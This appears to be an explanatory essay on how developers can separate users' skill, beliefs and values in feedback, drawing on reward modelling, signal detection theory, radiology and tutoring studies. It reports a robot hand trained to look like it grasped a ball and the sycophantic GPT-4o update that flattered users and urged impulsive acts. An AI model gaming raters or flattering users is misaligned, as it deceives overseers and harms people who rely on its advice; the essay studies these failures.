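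They tested the effect of overlap on the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. Raters judging helpfulness had mostly seen ordinary requests, while those judging harmlessness had seen attempts to elicit harmful responses. An augmented version of the data supplied synthetic labels for the missing combinations of objective and prompt type, so they could vary how closely the two matched. They told the reward models which objective each judgement followed. When the match was perfect in the training data, all three reward models were less than 55% accurate on the unseen combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the match weakened. A reward model trained to ignore clues about the type of prompt did better than the others when there was some overlap, but it could not make up for having none.

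Correlations between features of the answers can cause similar trouble. In another experiment, the true reward depended on how truthful an answer was and how well it followed instructions. The reward model was tested on data in which these two features were negatively correlated. It was 64.5% accurate if the features had been uncorrelated in training, and 57.8% accurate if their correlation in training had been 0.9. The two effects were still identified in principle, but the reward model had seen few answers that were truthful but followed instructions poorly, or the reverse.

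Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to raters at random where possible. Their experiment assumed that users' objectives are observed. They acknowledge that real developers do not observe them, and suggest asking users for reasons or drawing on their history. For a user model, this brings back the original problem, because a user's objective is part of the latent state the developer wanted to infer.

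### What the rater believes happened

Raters can also misjudge what they are rating. In an early simulation that Lang and Forré describe, people trained a robot hand to grasp a ball by rating videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but the raters approved because it looked like a grasp. The training then reinforced placing the hand in front of the ball.

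Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to interpret feedback as a judgement of what the rater believes happened. If the developer knows that the raters thought the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is good evidence that they value grasping. Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features and assume that the rater gives each feature a fixed weight, which may be negative. Then

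true value = sum of (true strength of feature × weight),

feedback = sum of (believed strength of feature × weight).

The developer knows the feedback and both sets of strengths, and wants to find the weights. In a version of one of their examples, a programmer gives a score of 1 to code that she believes is valid and safe, but she has missed a security hole. The developer can infer from her score that validity has a weight of 1, but the weight of a security hole could be anything. If it were positive, training would encourage security holes.

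Now she sees another valid piece of code, notices that it has a security hole and gives it −4. The weight of a security hole must be −5, so the true value of the first piece of code is also −4. The developer has worked out what she wants, even though she misjudged the first piece and never corrected her score.

In general, some changes to the weights would not alter the feedback on anything the rater saw. These changes leave the true value of possible behaviour ambiguous only if they affect it. They have no effect if, for example, the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the rater believed she saw in various observations. Prior knowledge can also remove some of the ambiguity. If two weights are known to be equal and opposite, evidence about one of them is enough.

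However, the developer has to know the rater's beliefs. If the people watching the robot had realised that the hand was only in front of the ball and approved because it was getting close, the developer would wrongly conclude that they had approved of a grasp. Lang and Forré therefore let the developer use any belief model flexible enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. If no ambiguity remains in the flexible model, it gives the right values. But greater flexibility can only add ambiguity, so it may take more observations to remove it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not yet tried this. For a simple task like grasping a ball, a developer could instead ask the raters what they thought they saw.

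### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to user ratings. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's later explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the company's primary reward signal. Outsiders cannot rerun the training to check this explanation, but sycophancy is a plausible result of treating a click as a measure of quality.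 A user who gives a thumbs-up to "You're right to quit your job" may have good reason to think the advice is sound, or may enjoy being agreed with. In Lang and Forré's terms, the click reflects how good the advice seemed, so training on it rewards advice for seeming good.

OpenAI had evidence against the update before releasing it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, says some testers found the model slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users evaluated it favourably in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users. Those evaluations probably shared an error with the thumbs-up clicks, because both recorded how users felt about answers soon after reading them, so their agreement was weak evidence that the update was good. The testers' impressions were vaguer but less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

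OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice whose results users eventually see, such as advice to quit a job. It would help less with errors they never discover, and an assistant may also change what satisfies its users.

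## Designing tasks that separate skill, beliefs and values

ChatGPT's thumbs-up clicks recorded whether users liked an answer, but not whether it was right. A developer who records both can learn much more about the user. Caplin wants researchers to design this kind of data. They first work out which records would separate what people want from what they believe, then build a survey or experiment that produces them. One example is the forced failures that can expose a self-reinforcing bias.

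Caplin illustrates the problem with a maths test. The classical theory of choice assumes that people have perfect information, so under it a wrong answer can only mean that the student preferred that answer, and even a student who got everything wrong would fit the theory. An observer who has the answer key, and assumes that students would rather be right, can conclude that the student doesn't know the material. Caplin uses the term *state-dependent stochastic choice data* for records that pair choices with the truth, showing how often a person takes each action in each true state of the world.

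### Two users with equal skill

Suppose a developer shows users answers, half of which contain an error, and asks them to flag the wrong ones. User G flags 84% of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and 16% of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). User H flags 93% and 31%. H catches more errors but raises more false alarms, so it isn't obvious who is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

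*Signal detection theory* separates this skill from a user's readiness to flag. It assumes that each answer arouses some level of suspicion, and that the user flags the answer if her suspicion exceeds a threshold. For right answers, the levels follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong answers, the distribution has the same spread but a mean of d′. A larger d′ means that the two kinds of answer are easier for her to tell apart, and

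d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations. For example, 84% of a normal distribution lies below one standard deviation above the mean, so z(84%) = 1.

| | User G | User H |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 31% |
| z(hit rate) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Skill, d′ | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold | 1.0 | 0.5 |

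The users are equally skilled, but H needs less suspicion before she flags an answer. To keep her expected loss as low as possible, a user should flag an answer when

(odds of an error) × (likelihood ratio) × (loss from a miss / loss from a false alarm) > 1.

The odds are what she believes before reading the answer. The likelihood ratio says how many times likelier her level of suspicion is for a wrong answer than for a right one. It equals 1 at G's threshold and 0.37 at H's. If both users choose their thresholds well, the odds multiplied by the ratio of losses must come to 1 for G and to 1/0.37 = 2.7 for H. Many combinations of belief and loss give 2.7:

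| H's believed chance of an error | Odds | Loss from a miss, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 24 |

As with p and L in the accept-or-check example, more answers of the same kind would only measure the product of the two factors more precisely. To separate them, the developer can ask H how many of the answers she expects to be wrong, or tell her that half of them are. Suppose she is told this and believes it. If her threshold moves to G's, she had been overestimating the error rate. If it stays at 0.5, she already believed that half were wrong, and a miss matters 2.7 times as much to her as a false alarm.

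H could also have chosen the wrong threshold. If she moves it only half as far as her beliefs and losses justify, the true product is 7.4. The developer can test for this by fixing the losses too, for example by deducting 2.7 times as many points for a miss as for a false alarm. When the odds and losses are both known, a user who cares only about points should have a threshold of 0.5, so any other threshold is a mistake.

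Asking users to pick the wrong answer from a pair would measure only their skill. Choosing within a pair doesn't require a threshold, so G and H would both be right 92% of the time.

Changing the losses can also change the skill. Caplin describes a study of baseball umpires, whose calls researchers can check against film. The umpires made fewer mistakes when a call mattered more, and more mistakes just after important calls, perhaps because their attention was depleted. A developer who pays users to catch errors may therefore measure a higher d′ than the same users have when they read an assistant's answers for a memo they don't care about.

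### What remains without the normal curves

The figure of 2.7 depends on the normal distributions. Caplin describes a weaker condition, which Caplin and Martin call "no improving action switches". It requires only that a person could not have done better by replacing one action with another every time they took the first.

Out of 1,000 answers, H flags 465 wrong ones and 155 right ones, and accepts 35 wrong ones and 345 right ones. Accepting everything she flagged would have removed 155 false alarms but added 465 misses, so she must consider a miss at least a third as bad as a false alarm. Flagging everything she accepted would have removed 35 misses but added 345 false alarms, so she can consider a miss at most about 10 times as bad. The same calculation for G gives a range from 0.2 to 5.3. The ranges overlap, so G and H could have exactly the same values.

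These bounds assume rational expectations, which here means that H knows how often the answers are wrong. They also use only averages. Overall, 9% of the answers H accepts are wrong, but she may be almost certain of some and doubtful about others.

The analyst also learns something when no plausible values satisfy the condition. Caplin discusses a laboratory experiment on hiring. In one treatment, the women employers rejected were more productive than the men they hired, so the employers would have earned more by reversing all their choices. Martin and Marx took this as evidence of prejudice because it holds regardless of what the employers had learned from the résumés.

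### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Outside an experiment, an analyst may not know the truth about every case. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) faced this problem in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, which studies radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. According to the summary of a talk by Chan, *Selection with Skills*, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often in similar patients also had higher false omission rates, meaning that a larger share of the patients they cleared had the disease. The standard approach attributes differences in diagnosis rates to preferences alone, but then the radiologists who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer cases.

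A calculation shows why this is evidence about skill. Suppose patients are assigned at random to two radiologists, so that pneumonia is equally common in both groups.

| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 7% | 9% |
| Patients whose pneumonia the radiologist missed | 1% | 2% |
| Correct diagnoses, if 5% of patients have pneumonia | 4% | 3% |
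| False positives, if 5% of patients have pneumonia | 3% | 6% |

If the true rate were 4% or 6%, the last two rows would change by the same amount for both radiologists. The second radiologist would still make fewer correct diagnoses and more false ones, and so is less skilled whatever the rate is. The exact skill levels of both radiologists depend on the rate. Chan and colleagues similarly describe skill and preferences as partially identified when the assignment of patients is as good as random.

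The study covered 4.67 million chest X-rays. Differences in skill accounted for 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in missed cases, Health Imaging reports. Skill can also affect how often radiologists diagnose the disease by changing their threshold for diagnosis. According to *The role of diagnostic skill* in Microeconomic Insights, radiologists seem to consider missing a case worse than treating a healthy patient, which leads the less skilled to diagnose more patients.

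For example, someone with User H's beliefs and losses but a d′ of 3 would flag 97% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, or about 54% of all answers. H flags 62% of all answers and still misses more errors. An observer who ignored skill might conclude that H was more worried about errors, even though their losses are the same.

The design holds the mix of patients fixed, and it works only if missed cases are discovered at the same rate for every radiologist. Inferring preferences also requires an assumption about beliefs, because a radiologist who overestimates how common pneumonia is would also have a low threshold for diagnosing it, without caring any more about missed cases.

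### Detecting a mistake without asking for beliefs

Some behaviour is a mistake under any values that the analyst is willing to consider. Suppose a user accepts an assistant's confidently worded answers and checks its hesitant ones. The developer audits both kinds and finds that 20% of the confident answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the hesitant ones. Let L be her loss from an error and c the effort of checking. Accepting the confident answers makes sense only if 0.20L is at most c, and checking the hesitant ones only if 0.05L is at least c. No positive L and c satisfy both conditions, so she must be wrong about which answers are risky.

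This conclusion assumes that L and c do not depend on the wording. If the assistant hedges more on legal questions, and legal errors harm her more, her behaviour may be sensible. So the developer needs a feature of the answers that predicts errors but does not affect what is at stake.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) works out when this kind of reasoning is valid for doctors, judges and managers, whose preferences and information researchers cannot observe, and derives a statistical test. The test implied that at least 20% of judges making pretrial release decisions in New York City systematically misjudged the risk of misconduct given defendants' characteristics.

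When a court detains a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released, so the analyst can only put bounds on that risk. Caplin therefore describes Rambachan's method as one of partial identification. A developer can avoid this problem by auditing the answers a user accepted as well as those she checked.

The test can detect wrong beliefs without measuring values. But a judge who passes it may still be mistaken, because some set of preferences might make the mistake look sensible. A user who checked every answer would pass if a large enough L could justify the checking, even if she actually did it because she greatly overestimated the error rate.

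### Asking radiologists for probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) collected both beliefs and decisions from 227 radiologists, who assessed X-rays of 324 past patients. For each possible condition, the radiologists gave the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The experiment independently varied whether radiologists saw an AI model's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the model did not use.

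Agarwal and colleagues used three designs to deal with different sources of error:

1. In the first, 159 radiologists saw different patients under each of the four conditions. Nobody could remember a case, but the design did not show how AI changed one person's view of one patient.
2. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed every patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart.
3. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Memory was no problem here, since the second assessment was meant to build on the first, but a second look might have changed their answers anyway.

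Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with the average assessment of five specialists. By this standard, the AI model outperformed 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the model's probabilities, they moved their own estimates closer to the model's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

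To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

log odds with AI = b × (evidence from AI) + d × (log odds without AI).

In this model, b is the weight a radiologist gives to the AI's evidence, measured as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and d is the weight given to the radiologist's own log odds. A radiologist who combined the two correctly would have b = d = 1. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at only 30%.

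If radiologists only underweighted the AI's evidence, AI would still help, but less than it could. The estimates suggest that they also treated this evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If the AI's factor of 4 comes from a shadow the radiologist has already taken into account, the correct probability is still 20%, and moving to 30% makes the assessment worse. According to the model, radiologists would update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. On average, AI made assessments less accurate in these cases and more accurate where radiologists moved in the right direction but not far enough.

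The stated probabilities also made it possible to measure the radiologists' values, which user H's hit and false-alarm rates did not. If a radiologist recommends treatment whenever the odds of disease exceed the weight they give a false positive divided by the weight they give a false negative, their decisions and stated probabilities together reveal that ratio. The median ratio was one half for the two main groups of conditions, which corresponds to treating when the probability of disease is above about 33%.

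On average, the radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Agarwal and colleagues therefore reject the clearest values-based explanation of how the radiologists used AI, which is that a motive such as fear of being sued made them willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. They also assigned accuracy bonuses at random in the first and third designs, and the bonuses made no significant difference.

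These results assume that radiologists act on the probabilities they state. Estimating the update also requires that a radiologist's probabilities for all conditions capture whatever the radiologist and the AI have both seen in the image. Any shared information missing from those probabilities would distort the estimates of b and d. A radiologist's opinion may also differ from one reading to the next, which Agarwal and colleagues partly address by using other radiologists' assessments of the same case.

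### The ABCs experiment

The radiology study was expensive to run and had relatively few assessments from each person. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, adapted the design to a task that anyone can do, so that they could measure each person's skill and beliefs about that skill separately. (The letters stand for ability, beliefs and calibration.)

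Researchers recruited 732 Americans online to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Half of the people pictured were aged 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26, which made the task hard but gave every question a correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI model's estimate for half of the photographs, while the other 239 never saw one. Participants knew that the AI was better at the task than the average person but worse than the best.

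From the photographs that participants judged alone, the study calculated two numbers for each of them:

- Ability is the share of photographs the participant got right, counting a probability above 50% as a judgement of "over 21".
- Calibration is minus the absolute difference between the participant's average confidence and ability. Confidence is the probability they gave to the answer they favoured. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time has a calibration of −15 percentage points, and the best possible value is zero.

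Most participants (79.5%) were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who used it would have done better by copying its answers. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more from AI. Among people of equal calibration, those whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained 2.2 points less. People with low ability and good calibration gained the most, nearly 10 points.

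Errors in measuring ability might have produced the calibration result, much as an imperfect skills test earlier made trust seem to help users catch mistakes. Caplin and colleagues corrected for this in an online appendix. They repeatedly split the 80 photographs used to measure ability into two sets and used the estimate from one set to correct the estimate from the other. With this correction, the extra gain from calibration rose to 1.8 points.

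The appendix also separates the photographs the AI got right from those it got wrong. AI raised accuracy by 13.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 17.4 points when it was wrong. More confident people gained less when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it. Less confident people seemed to lose more accuracy when it was wrong, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

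The calibration score can hide errors that cancel out. Someone who is certain about half of the photographs, 60% confident about the rest, and right about 80% of each half gets a perfect score, because average confidence and accuracy are both 80%. An alternative measure gave a similar result, and it should detect such errors because it is based on how strongly the truth depends on the stated probability.

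The experiment identifies skill and beliefs about that skill while holding values roughly fixed. Participants had the best chance of winning a $5 bonus if they reported their beliefs honestly, and they had no other stake in a stranger's age. The experiment assigned AI at random but not calibration, and well-calibrated people may differ from others in other ways. Caplin and colleagues estimate that perfect calibration would let AI reduce the gap between strong and weak performers by 61% instead of 34%. This estimate would predict the effects of calibration training well only if people who learned to be calibrated gained as much as those who already were.

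Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the same two measures, ability and calibration, to the 227 radiologists. For each patient, Martin calculated both measures from the radiologist's other patients. Otherwise, one unusually bad assessment would have both lowered the radiologist's measured ability and raised the apparent benefit of AI.

Across 15 findings, AI raised radiologists' accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. When the analysis included both ability and calibration, radiologists gained 0.69 points less for each standard deviation of ability and 0.49 points more for each standard deviation of calibration. Calibration on its own had no relation to the gain, because the more accurate radiologists were also better calibrated (the coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.7) and the two opposite relations cancelled out.

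This is only moderate support for the first experiment. Martin, who also worked on that experiment, did not preregister the analysis. The relation with calibration was positive in every subsample but not statistically significant in several, including the first design, the second design and the assessments with clinical history. It was also not significant when Martin measured calibration by comparing probabilities with the frequency of disease.

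### How long a choice takes

Response times can reveal something about preferences that choices alone do not. Suppose a user repeatedly compares answers X and Y and picks X 60% of the time. If her opinion varies between occasions, she may not value X more on average. She might feel that X is better by 1 on 60% of occasions and that Y is better by 10 on the other 40%, so that on average she values Y more by 3.4. The Bradley-Terry model excludes such cases by assuming symmetric variation.

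In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer replace this assumption with one about time, that people decide faster when they feel a larger difference. Suppose two users both choose X 60% of the time:

| Time limit | First user: has chosen X | First user: has chosen Y | Second user: has chosen X | Second user: has chosen Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 25% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 5 seconds | 45% | 25% | 30% | 38% |
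| None | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The first user chose X more often than Y at every time limit. Shorter limits select larger differences, so differences above any given size favour X at least as often as Y. The average difference must therefore favour X too, whatever the shape of the variation. The second user's quickest, and therefore strongest, choices favour Y, so the data do not establish that she prefers X.

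The method identifies which answer a person values more on average, given how they perceive the answers. It does not separate values from beliefs, because a person may quickly choose an answer they wrongly think is correct. It also assumes that the relation between response time and strength of feeling is the same for both answers, and that nothing else affects response time.

In this model, a long delay means that the user sees little difference between the options, whereas in Lijo's model of checking, users spend longer on an answer when they have more at stake. A user who accepts an answer within a second may be sure it is right or may not care. In a conversation, she also has to read the answers, so a longer answer takes more time regardless of what she thinks of it. A developer could reduce this problem by showing her two short options she has already read and timing only the choice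 between them.

### From tasks to conversations

The experiments work because users make many similar decisions, have few possible actions, and leave a record that researchers can compare with the truth. Conversations with an assistant usually lack all three. A lawyer might ask about a contract, challenge one point in the answer, ignore the rest and change the subject. Her silence about the other points doesn't clearly mean she decided to accept them, and nobody may ever find out whether they were right.

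Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI. Their radiologists saw a list of probabilities, and participants in the ABCs experiment saw a single percentage from an AI calibrated for those photographs. A chat assistant gives reasons, answers objections and may be reliable about contracts but not about tax. A user could learn from its reasons, rather than only decide how much weight to give a number. The weight of 0.26 that radiologists gave to an image classifier's evidence is therefore a poor guess for the weight a user gives to a written argument.

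Chan and colleagues' comparison between radiologists would also fail in ordinary conversations, because users choose their own questions. An expert who asks harder questions may miss more errors than a novice who asks easy ones. The developer would have to give both users the same kinds of answer to check. Rambachan's reasoning seems easier to transfer, since an assistant could randomly vary how confident its wording is without changing the content, and the developer could audit a sample of the answers. But the test could detect a user's mistake only if the answers' error rate differed with the wording.

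A more practical approach is to insert a short task into the conversation, with the user's consent. For example, an assistant could give the lawyer 40 one-sentence summaries of contract clauses, tell her that half are wrong, and ask her to flag those and state a probability for each. If she performed like user G, the standard error of her d′ would be about 0.5, so her true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 3. Halving that error would take 160 summaries, as many items as participants judged in the ABCs experiment, and few users would agree to that often.

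Pooling results from similar users would reduce the number of test items needed per user, but it assumes that the users really are similar. Skill measured this way should carry over reasonably well to other contracts that she reads with the same care. Her stated probabilities may carry over to similar clauses. Her threshold is the least likely to carry over, because missing an error in the test has no consequences for her, while missing one in a client's contract might lose her the client.

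## Tracking a state that the assistant changes

The clause-checking task would measure the lawyer's skill on one afternoon. A month later she may have learnt from the assistant's explanations, fallen out of practice because it does the reading for her, or come to trust it more. A developer who wants to follow her over time needs a *state-space model*. Its *transition equation* describes how the latent state changes from one session to the next, and its *measurement equation* describes how each observation depends on the state at that moment. The assistant's actions belong in both equations, because its help can raise her score today and change what she knows tomorrow.

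A simple version for a user's unaided skill, θ, is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g + b aₜ,

yₜ = θₜ + c aₜ + error,

where y is her score in session t, and a is 1 if the assistant helps in that session and 0 if it doesn't. She gains g points of skill per session by working alone. Help changes that gain by b and adds c points to the session's score. If help keeps her from learning, b is negative.

When the assistant helps in every session, her average score is (θ₀ + c) + (g + b)t. Her record therefore determines the sums θ₀ + c and g + b, but not any of the four quantities individually.

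| | User J | User K |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill at the start, θ₀ | 50 | 65 |
| Points that help adds to a score, c | 20 | 5 |
| Skill gained per session without help, g | 2 | 0 |
| Change in that gain due to help, b | −1 | 1 |
| Assisted score after 10 sessions | 80 | 80 |
| Unaided skill after 10 sessions with help | 60 | 75 |
| Unaided skill after 10 sessions without help | 70 | 65 |

Both users' assisted scores start at 70 and rise by one point per session, but the assistant's help has lowered J's skill by 10 points and raised K's by 10.

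### Knowledge tracing

*Bayesian knowledge tracing* is a widely used state-space model of a student practising a skill. Its state has only two values, since the student either knows the skill or doesn't. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, describe its four parameters:

- Initial mastery is the chance that the student knows the skill at the start.
- Learning is the chance that one practice attempt teaches it to a student who doesn't know it.
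- Guess is the chance of a correct answer from a student who doesn't know the skill.
- Slip is the chance of a wrong answer from a student who does.

Nobody forgets in the basic model, so the chance that a student still lacks the skill at the nth attempt is (1 − initial mastery)(1 − learning)ⁿ⁻¹. The average share of correct answers at that attempt is

1 − slip − (1 − slip − guess)(1 − initial mastery)(1 − learning)ⁿ⁻¹.

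This curve levels off at 1 − slip, and how fast it levels off gives the learning rate. Guess and initial mastery affect it only through the product (1 − slip − guess)(1 − initial mastery). With a slip of 0.1, a guess of 0.1 and an initial mastery of 0.20 give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a guess of 0 and an initial mastery of 0.29 give 0.9 × 0.71, or about 0.64. The average curve therefore can't show whether some students got their first answer right by luck or more of them already knew the skill.

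Beck and Chang compared three sets of parameters that produce the same performance curve, with initial mastery of 56%, 36% and 1%. Under the third set, a student would need eight more practice attempts than under the first to reach a 95% chance of knowing the skill, so a tutor that ends practice at that point would assign different amounts of practice depending on which set it used. Beck and Chang concluded that even large amounts of performance data are not enough to estimate the model, and that analysts have to add prior beliefs about plausible parameter values.

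They tested this on 360 children who used a reading tutor, treating each of 3,532 words as a separate skill. The model fitted without priors implied that a child would need 5,306 encounters with the word "Rome" to master it, compared with 16 when priors were used. Yet the two versions predicted other children's answers almost equally well (0.620 with priors and 0.614 without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The priors also improved the estimates of initial mastery when judged against how common each word is in English, which explained 16% of the variation in the estimates with priors and 1% without.

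### Do full answer sequences settle it?

Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, reply that Beck and Chang's examples do not show an identifiability problem. Knowledge tracing is a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unobserved state moves between a few values and each observation depends only on the state's current value. Doroudi and Brunskill use an earlier result about such models to show that the parameters are identified under mild conditions.

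The two sides are considering different data. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* separates two forms of the model, one that follows the average student and one that updates on each student's own answers. The two parameter sets above, with a learning rate of 0.1, show how much the second form adds:

| | Guess 0.1, initial mastery 0.20 | Guess 0, initial mastery 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 26% | 26% |
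| Second answer correct | 32% | 32% |
| Second correct, after a correct first answer | 68% | 90% |
| Second correct, after a wrong first answer | 20% | 12% |

If a student can't guess correctly, a correct first answer proves that she knows the skill, and she will get the next one right unless she slips. If guessing can work, some of the students who got the first answer right didn't know the skill.

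Three answers per student are enough in principle. Given whether a student knew the skill at the second attempt, the three answers are independent, so they work like the three proxies in Kruskal's theorem. This requires that knowing the skill makes a correct answer more likely, that some but not all students know it at the start, and that one attempt doesn't teach it to everyone.

Doroudi and Brunskill therefore seem to be right about full sequences, though their result assumes that the model is true and the data unlimited. *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* (Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet, 2021) studies what happens in a general class of these models when the conditions for identification barely hold. One condition is that the hidden states produce different distributions of observations, and as that difference vanishes, the parameters generally become impossible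 to identify. If knowing a skill raises the chance of a correct answer only from 85% to 90%, estimating the parameters may require data from far more students than a tutor has.

Doroudi and Brunskill also describe a separate problem, *semantic degeneracy*, in which the best-fitting parameters contradict what the model is supposed to mean. A fitted model might imply, for instance, that students who know a skill usually get it wrong. They show that this can happen when students learn differently from how the model assumes, such as gradually. More data would not fix this, because the model is wrong. *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, by Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, notes that the usual fitting algorithm can also settle on a local optimum or on degenerate parameters, and proposes limits on the parameters. For these reasons, priors like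 Beck and Chang's remain useful even if the model is identified.

Many newer systems use neural networks to predict the next answer without estimating an interpretable state. *UNVaMP* (Cook, Zerouali and colleagues) compares two versions of one such network. The purely predictive version was the most accurate of the models compared on three of four datasets. The other version, which had to base its predictions on a proficiency score for each skill, was only slightly less accurate. Both versions penalise large jumps between successive estimates, which makes the estimates more stable but also builds in an assumption about how quickly people learn.

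### A user who forgets

Knowledge tracing attributes every mistake by a knowledgeable student to a slip. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model one possible cause of mistakes, a limited memory. Their simulated user walks through a T-shaped maze, where an object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms at the top is the goal. At every step, she forgets each sighting of the object she remembers with probability φ. She acts almost optimally given what she remembers and how forgetful she is. With φ = 0 she looks once and walks to the goal, with 0.4 she looks several times, and with 0.7 she goes back to check. With φ = 1 she picks an arm at random without looking.

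An observer sees the maze and the user's moves, but not φ or the contents of her memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate both with a *nested particle filter*, an algorithm that keeps many weighted guesses:

1. It starts with a set of candidate forgetting rates, and for each of them a set of guesses about what the user remembers.
2. After each step, it adds what she has just seen to every guessed memory and deletes sightings at random, at the candidate rate.
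3. For each guessed memory, it calculates where she would think the goal is, and how likely a user with that belief and that forgetting rate would be to make the move she actually made.
4. It multiplies the weight of each guessed memory by this probability, and the weight of each candidate rate by the weighted average over its memories.
5. It rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and repeats the process for the next move.

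Suppose the user's probability of forgetting the ball at each step is either 0.1 or 0.4, and she saw it once, three steps ago. The probability that she has forgotten it is 27% at the lower rate and 78% at the higher rate. She then turns back, which she would do 10% of the time if she remembered the ball and 80% of the time if she didn't. The probability of her turning back is 29% at the lower rate and 65% at the higher rate. Her move is therefore evidence about both her forgetting rate, which is a lasting trait, and whether she remembers the ball now. If the two rates were equally likely before, the higher one now has a probability of 69%, and the overall probability that she has forgotten the ball rises from 53% to 90%.

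Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated users with 11 forgetting rates from 0 to 1. The average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78, and was below 0.01 after 100. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the filter put most of the weight on 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because users with these rates often make the same moves. Estimation was slower and less accurate when the users acted very randomly.

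This was a test under ideal conditions. The filter had the correct rules of the maze and the correct form of forgetting, and lacked only the rate. It also relied on every user wanting to reach the goal. A real user who never looks at the ball may expect to forget it, or may not care which arm she ends up in.

Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that uses the filter's estimates. It learnt to leave users with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and to tell the most forgetful which way to go. This help affects the evidence the filter receives next. A user who follows an instruction to turn right would do so whatever her forgetting rate, so her turn gives no evidence about that rate.

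### Scores achieved with help

Help has a similar effect on knowledge tracing, where it works like a higher guess rate. Working alone, a student who knows the skill might be right 90% of the time and one who doesn't 10%, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that a student knows it by 9. If an assistant raises the 10% to 85%, a correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.06. It would then take almost 40 assisted answers, all correct, to provide as much evidence as one correct answer without help.

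*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* builds a framework on this distinction between an assisted result and the state that the person carries into the next task. Its central quantity is the *residual effect*, the difference between a person's state after one history of interaction and the state the same person would have reached after another. If the alternative is ten sessions of unaided work, the residual effect on skill is −10 for J and 10 for K. The alternative could also involve AI, such as a different kind of assistant or the same help given later.

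The drop in performance when the assistant is taken away measures c, which is how much J gains from the tool while she has it. This drop is easy to confuse with the residual effect, but her score would fall by 20 points even if the help disappeared in the first session, before it could have affected her skill.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* applies the framework to four earlier studies. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school mathematics classes a chatbot with few restrictions and others a version designed to tutor. The tutor raised practice scores by 36 percentage points compared with classes that had neither. When students took an exam on matching problems a few minutes later, without help, the difference was −0.4 points (95% confidence interval −4.2 to 3.3). A developer who used practice scores as a proxy for expertise would have recorded a large gain in skill,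 although the exam results are consistent with at most a small one.

Practice scores also rose with the less restricted chatbot, by 14 points, but exam scores were 5.4 points lower than in the comparison classes. This difference is weak evidence of harm, because there were only 44 classrooms and the interval in the reanalysis, which allows for this, includes zero (−12.4 to 1.5). The exam also came too soon to show what students would remember a month later.

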